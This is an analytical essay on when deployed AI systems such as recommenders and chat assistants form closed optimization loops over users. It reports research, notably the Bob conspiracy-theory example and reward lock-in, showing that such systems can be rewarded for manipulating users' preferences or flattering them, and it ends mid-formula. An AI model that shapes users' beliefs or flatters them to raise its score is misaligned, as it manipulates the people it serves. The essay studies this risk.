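# Which deployment architectures give an AI model a closed optimization loop over its users

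## What makes an optimization loop over a person closed?

An optimization loop over a person is closed when a computer system observes something about that person, acts on them, measures the result, and changes so that actions that scored well become more likely. News feeds, shopping sites and chat assistants all do some of this. Whether a product does all of it to the same people depends on how its developers build and run it, so two products can use the same AI model and only one have a closed loop.

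François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and then worked at Google, warned about such loops in March 2018, first in a Twitter thread and then in his essay "What Worries Me About AI", published on 28 March. Morlock Elloi (2018), in *Please show some conscience*, copied the thread to the mailing list nettime. Facebook was under fire at the time because the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly acquired information on 50 million people, but Chollet thought the loss of privacy was the smaller problem. He argued that as people moved more of their lives online, a platform could measure a great deal about them, and it also decided what they read. Anyone with "both perception and action" could set up "an optimization loop for human behavior": observe the targets, adjust what they see, and repeat until they show the desired opinions and behaviour. According to a summary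 of the essay, *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, he concluded that a sufficiently advanced algorithm could hijack people's beliefs this way. His remedy was to leave users in control of the algorithm's objective, as they are with a search engine.

This argument is about what a platform could do. Chollet pointed to Facebook's experiments on users' moods but granted that mass control had not arrived. He attributed this to the state of the technology, saying that ad targeting across the industry ran on logistic regression, a simple statistical method, until 2015. That explanation mostly no longer holds. His focus on Facebook also drew objections. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) records the journalist Glenn Greenwald's reply that Google was also a major exploiter of AI, and Chollet's answer that essentially nothing in the threat applied to Google, his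 own employer. Fil Menczer, an informatics professor, told the magazine that search engines, like social media, try to predict what will engage a person. Menczer's argument is stronger, because the loop depends on how a product works, and a company's reputation is a poor guide to that.

Chollet's formula also needs refining. A system can perceive people and act on them for years without getting any better at influencing them, so perception and action are not enough for optimization. A loop can also run without the operator he pictured, who wants users to hold particular opinions. If the system is scored on clicks, it may shift users' opinions simply because doing so raises the count.

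### The four links

Chollet called his loop "a RL loop". Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how it chooses actions to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

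*Physical AI* (2026) defines an open-loop controller as one that selects its input without measuring the outcome as it goes, and a closed-loop controller as one that uses observations to revise what it does. Engineers would call a wall thermostat a closed-loop controller because it responds to the room. In an optimization loop, the rule that picks the action has to change as well.

When the loop runs over a person instead of a room, it has four links: observe, act, measure and update. The system observes and acts on the *user state*, meaning whatever in a person affects how they respond and judge, such as preferences, beliefs, mood, habits and trust. The *measured signal* is what it records, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a return visit. The system can't see the user state directly, so it works from traces of it.

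Comparing a news feed with a printed newspaper shows what each link in the loop contributes. The feed is a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each user from a large collection, usually by predicting how the user will respond.

| Link | Personalised news feed | Printed newspaper | The feed without this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Software logs taps, follows and reading time, and infers interests | The publisher has a subscriber's address at most | The feed can still learn which posts do well in general, but not which post will move this reader |
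| Act | The feed ranks posts for one reader | Editors print one front page for everybody | A monitoring tool that records the reader and shows nothing |
| Measure | Software counts taps, minutes and return visits | The publisher counts copies sold, not articles read | Tailored posts whose effect nobody records |
| Update | The ranking model shifts towards what scored well | Editors pick tomorrow's page on the day's events and their own judgement | A fixed rule that responds to the reader but never improves |

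*Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (2020) calls an incomplete loop an "open-loop control system" if it has no sensing, and an "adaptation or monitoring system" if it has no means to act.

The newspaper is not perfectly open. A publisher who watches circulation fall for a year will change the paper, which is a kind of loop, though it is slow and does not respond to individual readers. *Physical AI* treats open and closed control as a spectrum for a similar reason, since an open-loop movement can sit inside a slower feedback loop. Any claim that a product has no loop needs the same caution, because a product with no loop within the hour may still have a working one over the quarter.

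Retraining a model can close a loop only if the update includes information about the effects of the system's own actions. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as open-loop with memory if new data enter its training set regardless of what it decided. For example, a feed that its developers retrain each night on encyclopedia articles changes every night but learns nothing about its effect on readers.

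Chat assistants fit the same scheme, with more information and more options at each link. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) compare social media feeds and assistants step by step. A feed infers interests from choices among visible items, while an assistant hears directly from people about what worries them and can ask for more. A feed mostly orders existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to the objection the user has just raised. Li and colleagues offer this as a conceptual mapping and do not claim that the harms are equally large. They also count the user's next request as "updating", which is looser than the test used here. That request shows that the person has responded, but the fourth link also requires something on the system's side to change in a direction that raises its score.

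### How far ahead, over whom, and stored where

Two closed loops can still differ a great deal. One difference is the *optimization horizon*, how far into the future the score reaches that training pushes up. In standard reinforcement learning the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about a third of a click today. With γ at 0 it counts for nothing, and the system is *myopic*: training credits each action only with its immediate result. A feed that its developers score on the next tap and a feed that they score on whether the reader still visits in six months may look identical on a given morning, but only the second gets credit for changing the reader in a way that pays later.

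Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat models, has a very short horizon. As Lambert describes it, RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators, usually paid, compare alternative answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how well people would like the answer. The language model then answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An episode is normally one prompt and one answer. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no later step at which having changed the reader could raise the reward.

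RLHF with paid annotators also breaks the loop because the people who judge the answers are not the people who later use the product. If a user becomes more trusting or more dependent, that change does not affect a reward model already trained on the annotators' judgements. The method can still do harm, since annotators can favour flattering answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rank the answers, given the risk of sycophancy (undue agreement with the user). Lambert also asks whether repetitive labelling shifts the labellers' own preferences.

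*Live user feedback*, meaning signals from people using the product, can restore the connection. Many applications now show a thumbs-up button or offer two answers side by side. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on the responses or only uses them to compare models depends on the application. *On-policy data* are interactions generated by the same version of the model that is now in training, though in preference training people also use the term for data from the current family of models. A loop that corrects itself round after round needs on-policy ratings, because ratings of another model's answers show how people react to that model rather than to the one in training.

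Loops differ in whom they learn from and whom they then act on. Some run separately for each user. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a reward model scores each exchange from the user's follow-up message, and the score adjusts two lists of numbers that represent that user, one reset at the end of the session and one kept. Other loops pool everybody's reactions to change one shared model, so what it learns from one person usually affects strangers. Pooled learning can still be personal. A shared model can learn from thousands of conversations how lonely people respond to a certain tone, and use that tone whenever a new user sounds lonely.

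An A/B test is the simplest kind of pooled loop. A developer gives one random group of users version A and another version B, compares the measured signal, and ships the version that did better. Neither version needs to learn anything, because the developer does the updating.

The remaining factor is where the update is stored. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes layers ranging from a model's parameters, or weights, which take the most resources to change, through external memory to the context window, the text the model processes when it answers. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) mainly distinguishes changing the weights from changing the text, and notes that widely deployed agents keep their experience in external stores by default. A system with fixed weights may therefore still be adapting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026)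 even proposes that agents learn mainly through memory after release, with the base model left unchanged.

An update in the conversation context is the most short-lived. If a user rejects one suggestion and the assistant tries a gentler one, the adjustment normally disappears when the session ends, and it counts as optimization only if the model moves towards whatever scores better with that user. A *memory store*, meaning notes or profiles that persist between sessions, preserves the change for one person. A change in the weights can reach every user of the model, and so can a developer's choice of version. Inspecting the model would not reveal the loop behind that choice, because it runs through the company's dashboards and meetings.

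### Learning what people want and changing it

Suppose a reader taps on twice as many cycling posts in June as in January. The reader may already have been interested in cycling, and the feed detected it. Months of cycling posts may also have created the interest. Or the feed may have shown more cycling posts, so the reader tapped on more of them without becoming more interested in cycling.

Pagan and colleagues give these possibilities separate names. In an *individual feedback loop*, the system's decisions change the person, such as a reader's opinion on a political issue. In a *feature feedback loop*, they change only what the system records about the person. For example, the time someone spends on a topic depends on what the feed offered, whether or not their interest changed. In an *ML model feedback loop*, the decisions affect the training data, as when a lender only learns about repayment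 from people who got a loan. The loops can coexist, and a log of taps is not enough to distinguish them. Li and colleagues similarly point out that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both.

A system can raise its measured score by learning what a user wants or by changing what the user wants. The second is *preference shaping*, whether or not anyone intended it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for the case where a system's own objectives end up in the user's preferences after long interaction. Because either process can raise the score, a rising score is weak evidence of good service. Knowing that a loop exists is not enough to tell when preference shaping would raise the score more than learning would, since that depends on incentives.

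One-off persuasion can influence a person without optimization. A campaign speech can change someone's mind for good, and so can a single argument from a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory. Neither is part of a loop if nobody records the effect and nothing changes as a result. The chatbot's argument becomes part of a loop once a developer logs whether it worked and, if it did, favours it next time.

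Influence is not bad in itself either. People go to teachers and therapists to be changed, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that many institutions hold that some preferences warrant deliberate shaping. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates change through learning or reasoning from changes that leave a person no better informed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a rule against all preference change would be too strict for recommenders as well, because users often consent to such change. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy the news less. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. Researchers still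 disagree about the distinction between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The four links do not depend on how that dispute is settled, and having all four does not make a loop good or bad. A good mathematics tutor who tests a pupil each week and drops the exercises that failed has closed all four. The tutor differs from a feed optimized for screen time mainly in the score, along with the pupil's chance to understand it and to leave. Chollet's remedy also changes the score, leaving the loop closed but letting the user choose what the algorithm optimizes for. This helps only partly, because a loop that has run for a year may have influenced what the user now chooses.

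## When does a closed loop reward changing the user?

A closed loop rewards changing a user when the change would raise the system's total score, after subtracting any score lost in making the change. Whether it does depends on how far into the future the score counts and whose reactions it includes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything the system might do. When a person supplies those numbers through clicks or ratings, the system's actions can change the rule.

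### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S (the situations that can arise), a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

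Carroll and colleagues' version, the *Dynamic Reward MDP* (DR-MDP), adds a set Θ of *cognitive states*. Each cognitive state θ is one condition that the user state can be in, as far as it affects how the person evaluates the system's behaviour. The transition function now covers the world and the person together:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given their states at step t and the action aₜ. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same recommendation can earn 10 points from a person in one state and −100 from the same person in another.

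Judging whether a system influenced a person requires some idea of how the person would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume an inaction policy, π_noop (for "no operation"), under which the system does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states the person would pass through under that policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person, so there is no such incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the distribution unchanged.

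The definition covers both good and bad influence, including side effects. Suppose a system earns reward only for acting at random, and its random actions happen to shift its users' moods. The objective creates an influence incentive under this definition, although the reward doesn't depend on the users. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues used a narrower definition, in which the system has to gain from controlling the person's state. The broader definition is more useful for judging a product, because the users change either way, but an influence incentive in this sense is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

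### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one user, Bob, and two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. His rewards are as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
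| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts in the natural state, in which he dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100 points. Each later one scores +100, because by then he likes them. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, meaning that each step is scored by the person's judgment at that moment.

| Horizon (steps) | Never show | Always show | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
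| 1 | 10 | −100 | Never show |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | Never show |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | Always show |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | Always show |

Over H steps, doing nothing yields 10H points and always showing conspiracy theories yields 100H − 200. The first conspiracy theory puts the system 110 points behind doing nothing, and each later step recovers 90, so influence yields more in total from the third step on. Mixed policies do no better. Stopping partway loses 100 points because influenced Bob objects when the system shows him nothing, and starting late leaves fewer steps with the higher reward. If the rewards go on indefinitely and training discounts them, always showing conspiracy theories wins when the discount factor γ is above 0.55, as it is by a wide margin at γ = 0.9.

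A larger penalty would delay the crossover without preventing it. If natural Bob hated the prospect enough to report −1,000 instead of −100, the crossover would move to 13 steps. He could also make his penalty grow with the horizon, so that influence is never optimal, but Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then inflate his own ratings in reply, and the escalation would never end. In a deployed system, people who dislike a video can't register a penalty in proportion to everything that might follow from it; they just skip it once.

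Carroll and colleagues also describe a more pleasant case with exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of this nudge yet object to what happens to Bob. The mathematics can therefore show when influencing a user increases reward, but not whether that influence is acceptable.

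In another of their examples, the person objects to influence in both the original and the changed state, but influencing them still produces more total reward. In the original state, doing nothing earns 5 points and influence earns 0. In the changed state, doing nothing earns 25 and influence earns 20. Over two steps, leaving the person alone earns 10 points, while influencing them once and then stopping earns 25, because the changed person rates everything higher. A feed scored on minutes of reading would have the same incentive if it could leave readers with less to do elsewhere, so that they read more whatever it showed them.

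### What a longer or shorter horizon does

Earlier researchers gave conflicting advice about horizons. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to prevent influence, while others gave examples in which even a one-step horizon produced it or a longer horizon removed it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 conversations to persuade someone of a view, a system trained on five-conversation episodes can't do it within an episode or be rewarded for it. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, as it does with Bob, by leaving time to make up for the reward lost at first. But it can also make the score include losses that influence causes later, and in that case a short horizon is more dangerous.

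Clickbait is their example of this last effect. When a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait, clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system with a horizon of one step therefore picks clickbait, while one that looks at least two steps ahead every time it chooses picks news, because it counts the later loss. This effect was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. If training uses episodes of fixed length, however, clickbait is still optimal on the last step, because the user's disappointment falls outside the episode.

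Chat assistants have a close parallel. *Position* (2026) argues that preference labels covering a single session reward whatever feels most supportive in the moment, often agreement with the user's framing of a problem, even when this leaves the user worse off later. If that is right, assistants flatter users partly because they are trained over too short a horizon, and a longer one might help.

The effects can combine so that influencing the person is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that. At a horizon of one step, the system cannot yet change the person. From two to five steps it can, but the later rewards don't make up for the initial loss. Influence is optimal from 6 to 15 steps,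 but not from 16 onwards, because the effect has worn off and the reward per step has turned negative. Someone who tested such a system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence the person at either.

A system can also influence users in several ways, each with its own thresholds. Lengthening a recommender's horizon to eliminate clickbait might make it long enough for the recommender to gain reward by building a compulsive habit. Carroll and colleagues present this case as hypothetical, but it is enough to rule out a general rule for setting the horizon. A developer has to ask which kinds of influence are plausible in a product and how long each takes to increase reward.

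A system's horizon can be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube's recommender always picked the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Such a recommender chooses one video at a time without planning ahead. But its predictions come from records of complete sessions, so a video that puts viewers in the mood to keep watching gets credit for what they watch next. If the developers repeatedly deploy the recommender, record new sessions and retrain the predictor, each round improves on the previous policy. Carroll and colleagues show that with sufficiently accurate predictions this procedure converges on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. They suggest treating the longest period covered by any of a recommender's metrics as its real horizon. In practice, noisy predictions, changing audiences, and developers' filtering and reordering of results may weaken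 the effect by an unknown amount. Even so, a company whose metric is monthly retention offers little reassurance by saying that it optimizes only the next recommendation.

### A general result, and what it assumes

Bob's case is a single example with invented numbers, but Theorem 1 in the paper is more general. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, in which the person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed. One particular action, available in some situation that the system can reach, changes the person, and nothing changes them back. If the system can earn more real-time reward per step from the changed person, averaged over the long run, than any policy could earn from the unchanged person, then for every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

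In Carroll and colleagues' proof, reaching the changed state takes a limited number of steps, so it can reduce total reward by only a limited amount. After that, the advantage grows at an average rate per step that they bound from below by a positive number ε. However small ε is, the accumulated gain eventually exceeds the initial loss.

The theorem doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is. It also assumes that the change is permanent. Bob doesn't meet this assumption, since he recovers as soon as the system stops, and influencing him is rewarded only because the system gives up no extra reward to keep him influenced. If a change wore off and the system had to give up reward every month to renew it, the gain would have to make up for those repeated losses. Most real changes in taste or trust probably fall between permanent and instantly reversible.

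The most important condition is that the changed person yields more reward per step. Without it, even a long horizon does not reward changing the user. For example, if Bob rated everything at −100 after being influenced, no horizon would make influencing him worthwhile. When the condition holds, the result also applies to welcome changes, such as a language course's pupils coming to enjoy studying. For a given product, it is therefore useful to find out which kinds of user produce the most of the measured signal, and whether the system can turn other users into them.

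### Whose judgement counts

The crossover at three steps depends on adding up Bob's reactions as they occur. Other training methods collect judgements at other times, and Carroll and colleagues match the main methods to three objectives.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Closest training method | Best policy for Bob, starting in the natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Reinforcement learning in recommenders | Show conspiracy theories if the horizon is three steps or more |
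| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Standard RLHF | Show them at any horizon |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Long-horizon training against a fixed reward model | Do nothing |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning fit the first row because their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and a click counts the same before and after the recommender has influenced the user. This happens without anyone deciding it should, because the log records both kinds of click in the same way.

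Final reward is more permissive towards influence. With a one-step horizon, showing Bob a conspiracy theory leaves him influenced, and he then scores that action at 100. Doing nothing leaves him in his natural state, in which he scores inaction at 10. The initial cost disappears because natural Bob's objection to seeing the theory isn't counted. Standard RLHF is similar in that annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected their state of mind. Flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of awkward facts can all win approval this way.

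That comparison is looser than the one for recommenders. In it, each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, and an answer gradually changes its reader. If a step is a whole answer instead, the same training counts as myopic. With paid annotators, the incentive is to influence them rather than the users.

Live user feedback removes that separation. Carroll and colleagues considered a chat assistant that receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message and is trained to maximize the total over the conversation. They classed this as real-time reward. With a single rating at the end of the conversation instead, it would be final reward. In 2024 they did not know of message-by-message ratings being commonly used this way. Developers have since begun to use such reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the training signal includes the "Love" reactions people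 attach to a chatbot's messages.

Initial reward counts only the original Bob's opinion, so the system gains nothing from winning over a later Bob. For natural Bob, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he has second thoughts, the best policy is to draw him back in, against what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a personal reward model from a user named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then trains for long-term reward under that model. It would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Asking users about their preferences again from time to time may not help, since someone who is locked in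 will confirm the old preference.

A fixed reward function can even push people away from the preferences it encodes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. As a poet, he comes to hate the life and rates every further step at −10, but the original reward function still favours poetry, so the assistant keeps encouraging him.

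Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a milder form of lock-in, in which the assistant keeps updating its picture of the user. In their model a user's values move at each step towards those that suit current circumstances, at rate w, and towards the assistant's picture of the user, at rate α. The assistant's picture moves towards the user's actual values at rate λ. If circumstances drift at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by

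(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With no pull from the assistant (α = 0), the lag is v / w. The paper's default settings make α and λ equal, which doubles the lag. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of user and assistant rises with α at every positive value, so any constant pull increases the error. When they simulated a sudden large change in circumstances, users whose assistants pulled weakly (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) stayed stuck and kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them.

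Some of this follows from the model's assumptions that there is a best set of values for the times, that users would move towards it unaided, and that an assistant only ever pulls them back towards their past selves. A good assistant might help someone adapt faster. The model still adds to the account of lock-in, because no assistant in it is rewarded for influencing its user. An out-of-date picture of the user and some persuasive power are enough to delay the user's adaptation. Updating that picture frequently (a high λ) shortens the lag but does not remove it.

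### From an incentive to actual behaviour

An influence incentive means that the best-scoring policy influences the user, but training often fails to find that policy. In Bob's case, it is hard to find by trial and error. If the system tries one conspiracy theory and then goes back to doing nothing, it loses 100 points twice, once from natural Bob and once from influenced Bob. Trying two in a row brings its score only to zero. It has to persist for three steps before it scores better than it would by leaving him alone.

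A platform with millions of users doesn't need to discover the whole sequence with one person. Some of its logs record that conspiracy content does well with users who already believe conspiracy theories, and others record newcomers becoming believers. A model trained on everyone's data can combine the two. This works only if people in the same state tend to respond alike, a simplifying assumption Carroll and colleagues make when they match training methods to objectives. They also assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, and that training covers the range of people it will meet. They describe their examples as proofs that failures can exist, and leave open whether today's recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

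There are practical reasons to doubt that most current products optimize over long horizons. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) lists the obstacles to long-horizon reinforcement learning in interactive products: a huge number of possible states, infrequent long-term feedback, and the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused an outcome. A subscription renewal, for example, comes once a month, after many recommendations. Many systems therefore learn from clicks, likes and views. This suggests that the more likely problem in current products is the clickbait kind, where influencing the user raises the reward immediately and the damage comes later. This kind also has documented cases, as Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait and sycophantic chatbots as consistent with their analysis. The same 2025 paper proposes a way to learn at several timescales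 together. That could reduce clickbait, but any method that makes it easier to learn from monthly renewals also makes it easier to learn slow influence on users.

The users in Carroll and colleagues' model react to the system but never plan around it. Real users sometimes do plan, for example by skipping a video they would enjoy to avoid getting more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game in which users commit to a strategy and an engagement-maximizing algorithm responds. Users decide deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. Someone who wants calm music for work may still linger on a favourite singer. If they spend twice as long on the singer as on the calm music and always accept both, the algorithm learns to play the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the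 algorithm, they have to turn the singer down more than half the time and give up some enjoyment now.

That sacrifice is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm, and for the rest the algorithm's objective prevails. An easy way to signal disapproval, such as an extra button that brings the user no direct benefit, considerably shortens the foresight required. But Shirali's users have fixed interests throughout a session, so the result concerns whether people can get what they already want. It is less reassuring about Bob, who after the first step would use the button to ask for more conspiracy theories.

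### Compared with what?

Influence is defined by comparison with a world without the system, and for many products that world is hard to specify. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Studies of social media have compared ranked feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, with random recommendations, with other recommenders and with no platform at all. These comparisons can give different answers, since a ranked feed might leave its readers calmer than a chronological one would but angrier than if they had never signed up. For a chat assistant, the alternative might be silence, a search engine, a friend or a competitor's assistant.

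The choice of baseline affects more than measurement, because an objective that penalises departures from a baseline makes it the standard of acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues think developers should be more cautious about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define. *Constructive Alignment*, which extends their model, rejects a single baseline for all products. It treats minimal intervention as suitable in some settings but inadequate where a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. For education, it suggests comparing a system with a human tutor. A tutoring program that makes its pupils keener on mathematics has influenced them a great deal compared with no tutoring, but perhaps not at all compared with a human tutor.

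## How far do recommenders that learn online close the loop?

The largest platforms' recommenders have all four links, and some learn from users' reactions within minutes. Many rank items by the immediate reaction they predict, but YouTube and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, have also deployed reinforcement learning that rewards recommendations for later satisfaction or return visits. Randomized experiments show that feeds can change people's opinions as well as their clicks, but none shows that a platform's training favoured a ranking because it changed opinions.

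### Inside a modern feed

X's (2026) documentation for its "For You" feed describes how such a system picks posts. When a user opens the feed, the software loads that person's recent likes, replies, shares and other reactions. It then collects candidate posts from two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix converts the user's history and every post into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together for similar things, and retrieves the posts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and anything the user has already seen.

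A neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1 then ranks what remains. For each post, it predicts the probability of fifteen reactions, including liking it, replying, lingering on it, following the author and reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. In an example with invented weights, a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. An irritating post with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.52, so it ranks higher.

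This score is myopic because every term concerns the reader's reaction to the post being scored. But one of the fifteen reactions, following the author, has lasting consequences, because Thunder can supply that author's posts from then on.

X's documentation covers how the feed selects posts but not how often X retrains the network. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes retraining at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One data stream carries users' actions, and another carries the information the model had when it made each recommendation. A program matches the two to create training examples, each pairing a recommendation with its outcome. Matching can take days, since someone may buy a product long after first seeing it. A training server updates its copy of the model as the examples arrive, and regularly copies the changes to the servers that handle users' requests.

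Updates to different parts of the model reach users at different speeds. Embeddings of individual users and items make up most of the model's several terabytes, but only a few of them change in any short period, so ByteDance copied the changed ones to the live model at intervals of minutes. The rest of the network, which all users share, changes slowly, and ByteDance copied it once a day. What the model learned about a particular person or video therefore reached users sooner than what it learned about how people respond in general.

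Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates helped on a public dataset of ad clicks. They measured how often the model scored a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. It did so about 79.4% of the time with no updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. The gain was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's own ad models, where online training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

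Parts of this process have since become faster. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram Reels cut the time that fresh video embeddings take to reach the live system from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. Engagement with new videos rose by 5–6%. Each embedding is the model's description of a video, so the main benefit is that Instagram can place new videos sooner.

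Kuaishou has built two similar advertising systems, each serving more than 400 million users. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes one that sends updated parameters to the live servers in real time, and *TAGR* (2026) describes another, for live streams, that does so periodically. Both systems use a reward model to score candidates generated by the current recommender, so training can also draw on estimated reactions to ads that nobody has seen.

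Updating a feed more often does not make it optimize further ahead. A feed that learns from clicks every minute is still myopic if it credits each click only to the item clicked. ByteDance wanted fast updates because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. Quick retraining lets a feed keep up with these shifts, including any that the feed itself causes.

The range of possible actions is also growing. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a Kuaishou system that generates video ads instead of only choosing among existing ones, so the video that would score best no longer has to exist already. One model predicts the content and style a user will like, other models produce a matching video, and users' reactions are the main objective in training. In live tests, ad revenue rose by up to 1.87% over a strong existing recommender. To save money, the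 system stores finished videos by predicted interest, so people with similar predicted interests may well see the same one.

### Training for return visits

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) compares a short-horizon and a long-horizon ranker on YouTube. The two had the same network structure and inputs and differed only in what they were trained to predict. The existing ranker predicted the immediate engagement from each video. For each clicked video, the new ranker's training target was the immediate engagement plus the estimated long-term value of the videos on the user's next home page. That estimate also includes the value of later visits, so a video gets credit for engagement across a chain of visits, up to a set number of days. In a three-week live test, the new ranker produced sessions with more engagement time.

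Another YouTube system, from 2019, had less control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that its learned policy changed which videos entered the ranking stage but did not determine the final page. YouTube judged the system on watch time.

YouTube later moved reinforcement learning into the ranking stage itself. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts. It orders videos by

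p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

Here p(leave) is the chance that the user abandons the list on reaching that video. The lift is the future reward YouTube expects if the user clicks, minus what it expects if they leave. The main reward measures satisfaction with what people watch. A small network with roughly 10,000 parameters learns these quantities continuously from the past few days of activity, using about 1% of traffic. It adds up observed rewards without estimating later ones, so it can credit a video only with what happens within those few days.

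Subtracting the value of leaving matters because people who leave one page often come back through another. When the researchers set that value to zero, the watch page's contribution to the satisfaction metric rose by 0.2%, but YouTube's overall metric fell by 0.46%. Without the subtraction, the system was credited with satisfaction that users would have found elsewhere on the site.

Kuaishou's reward is the return visit itself. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, start a clock when a user leaves the app and stop it when the user comes back. Training minimizes

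T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

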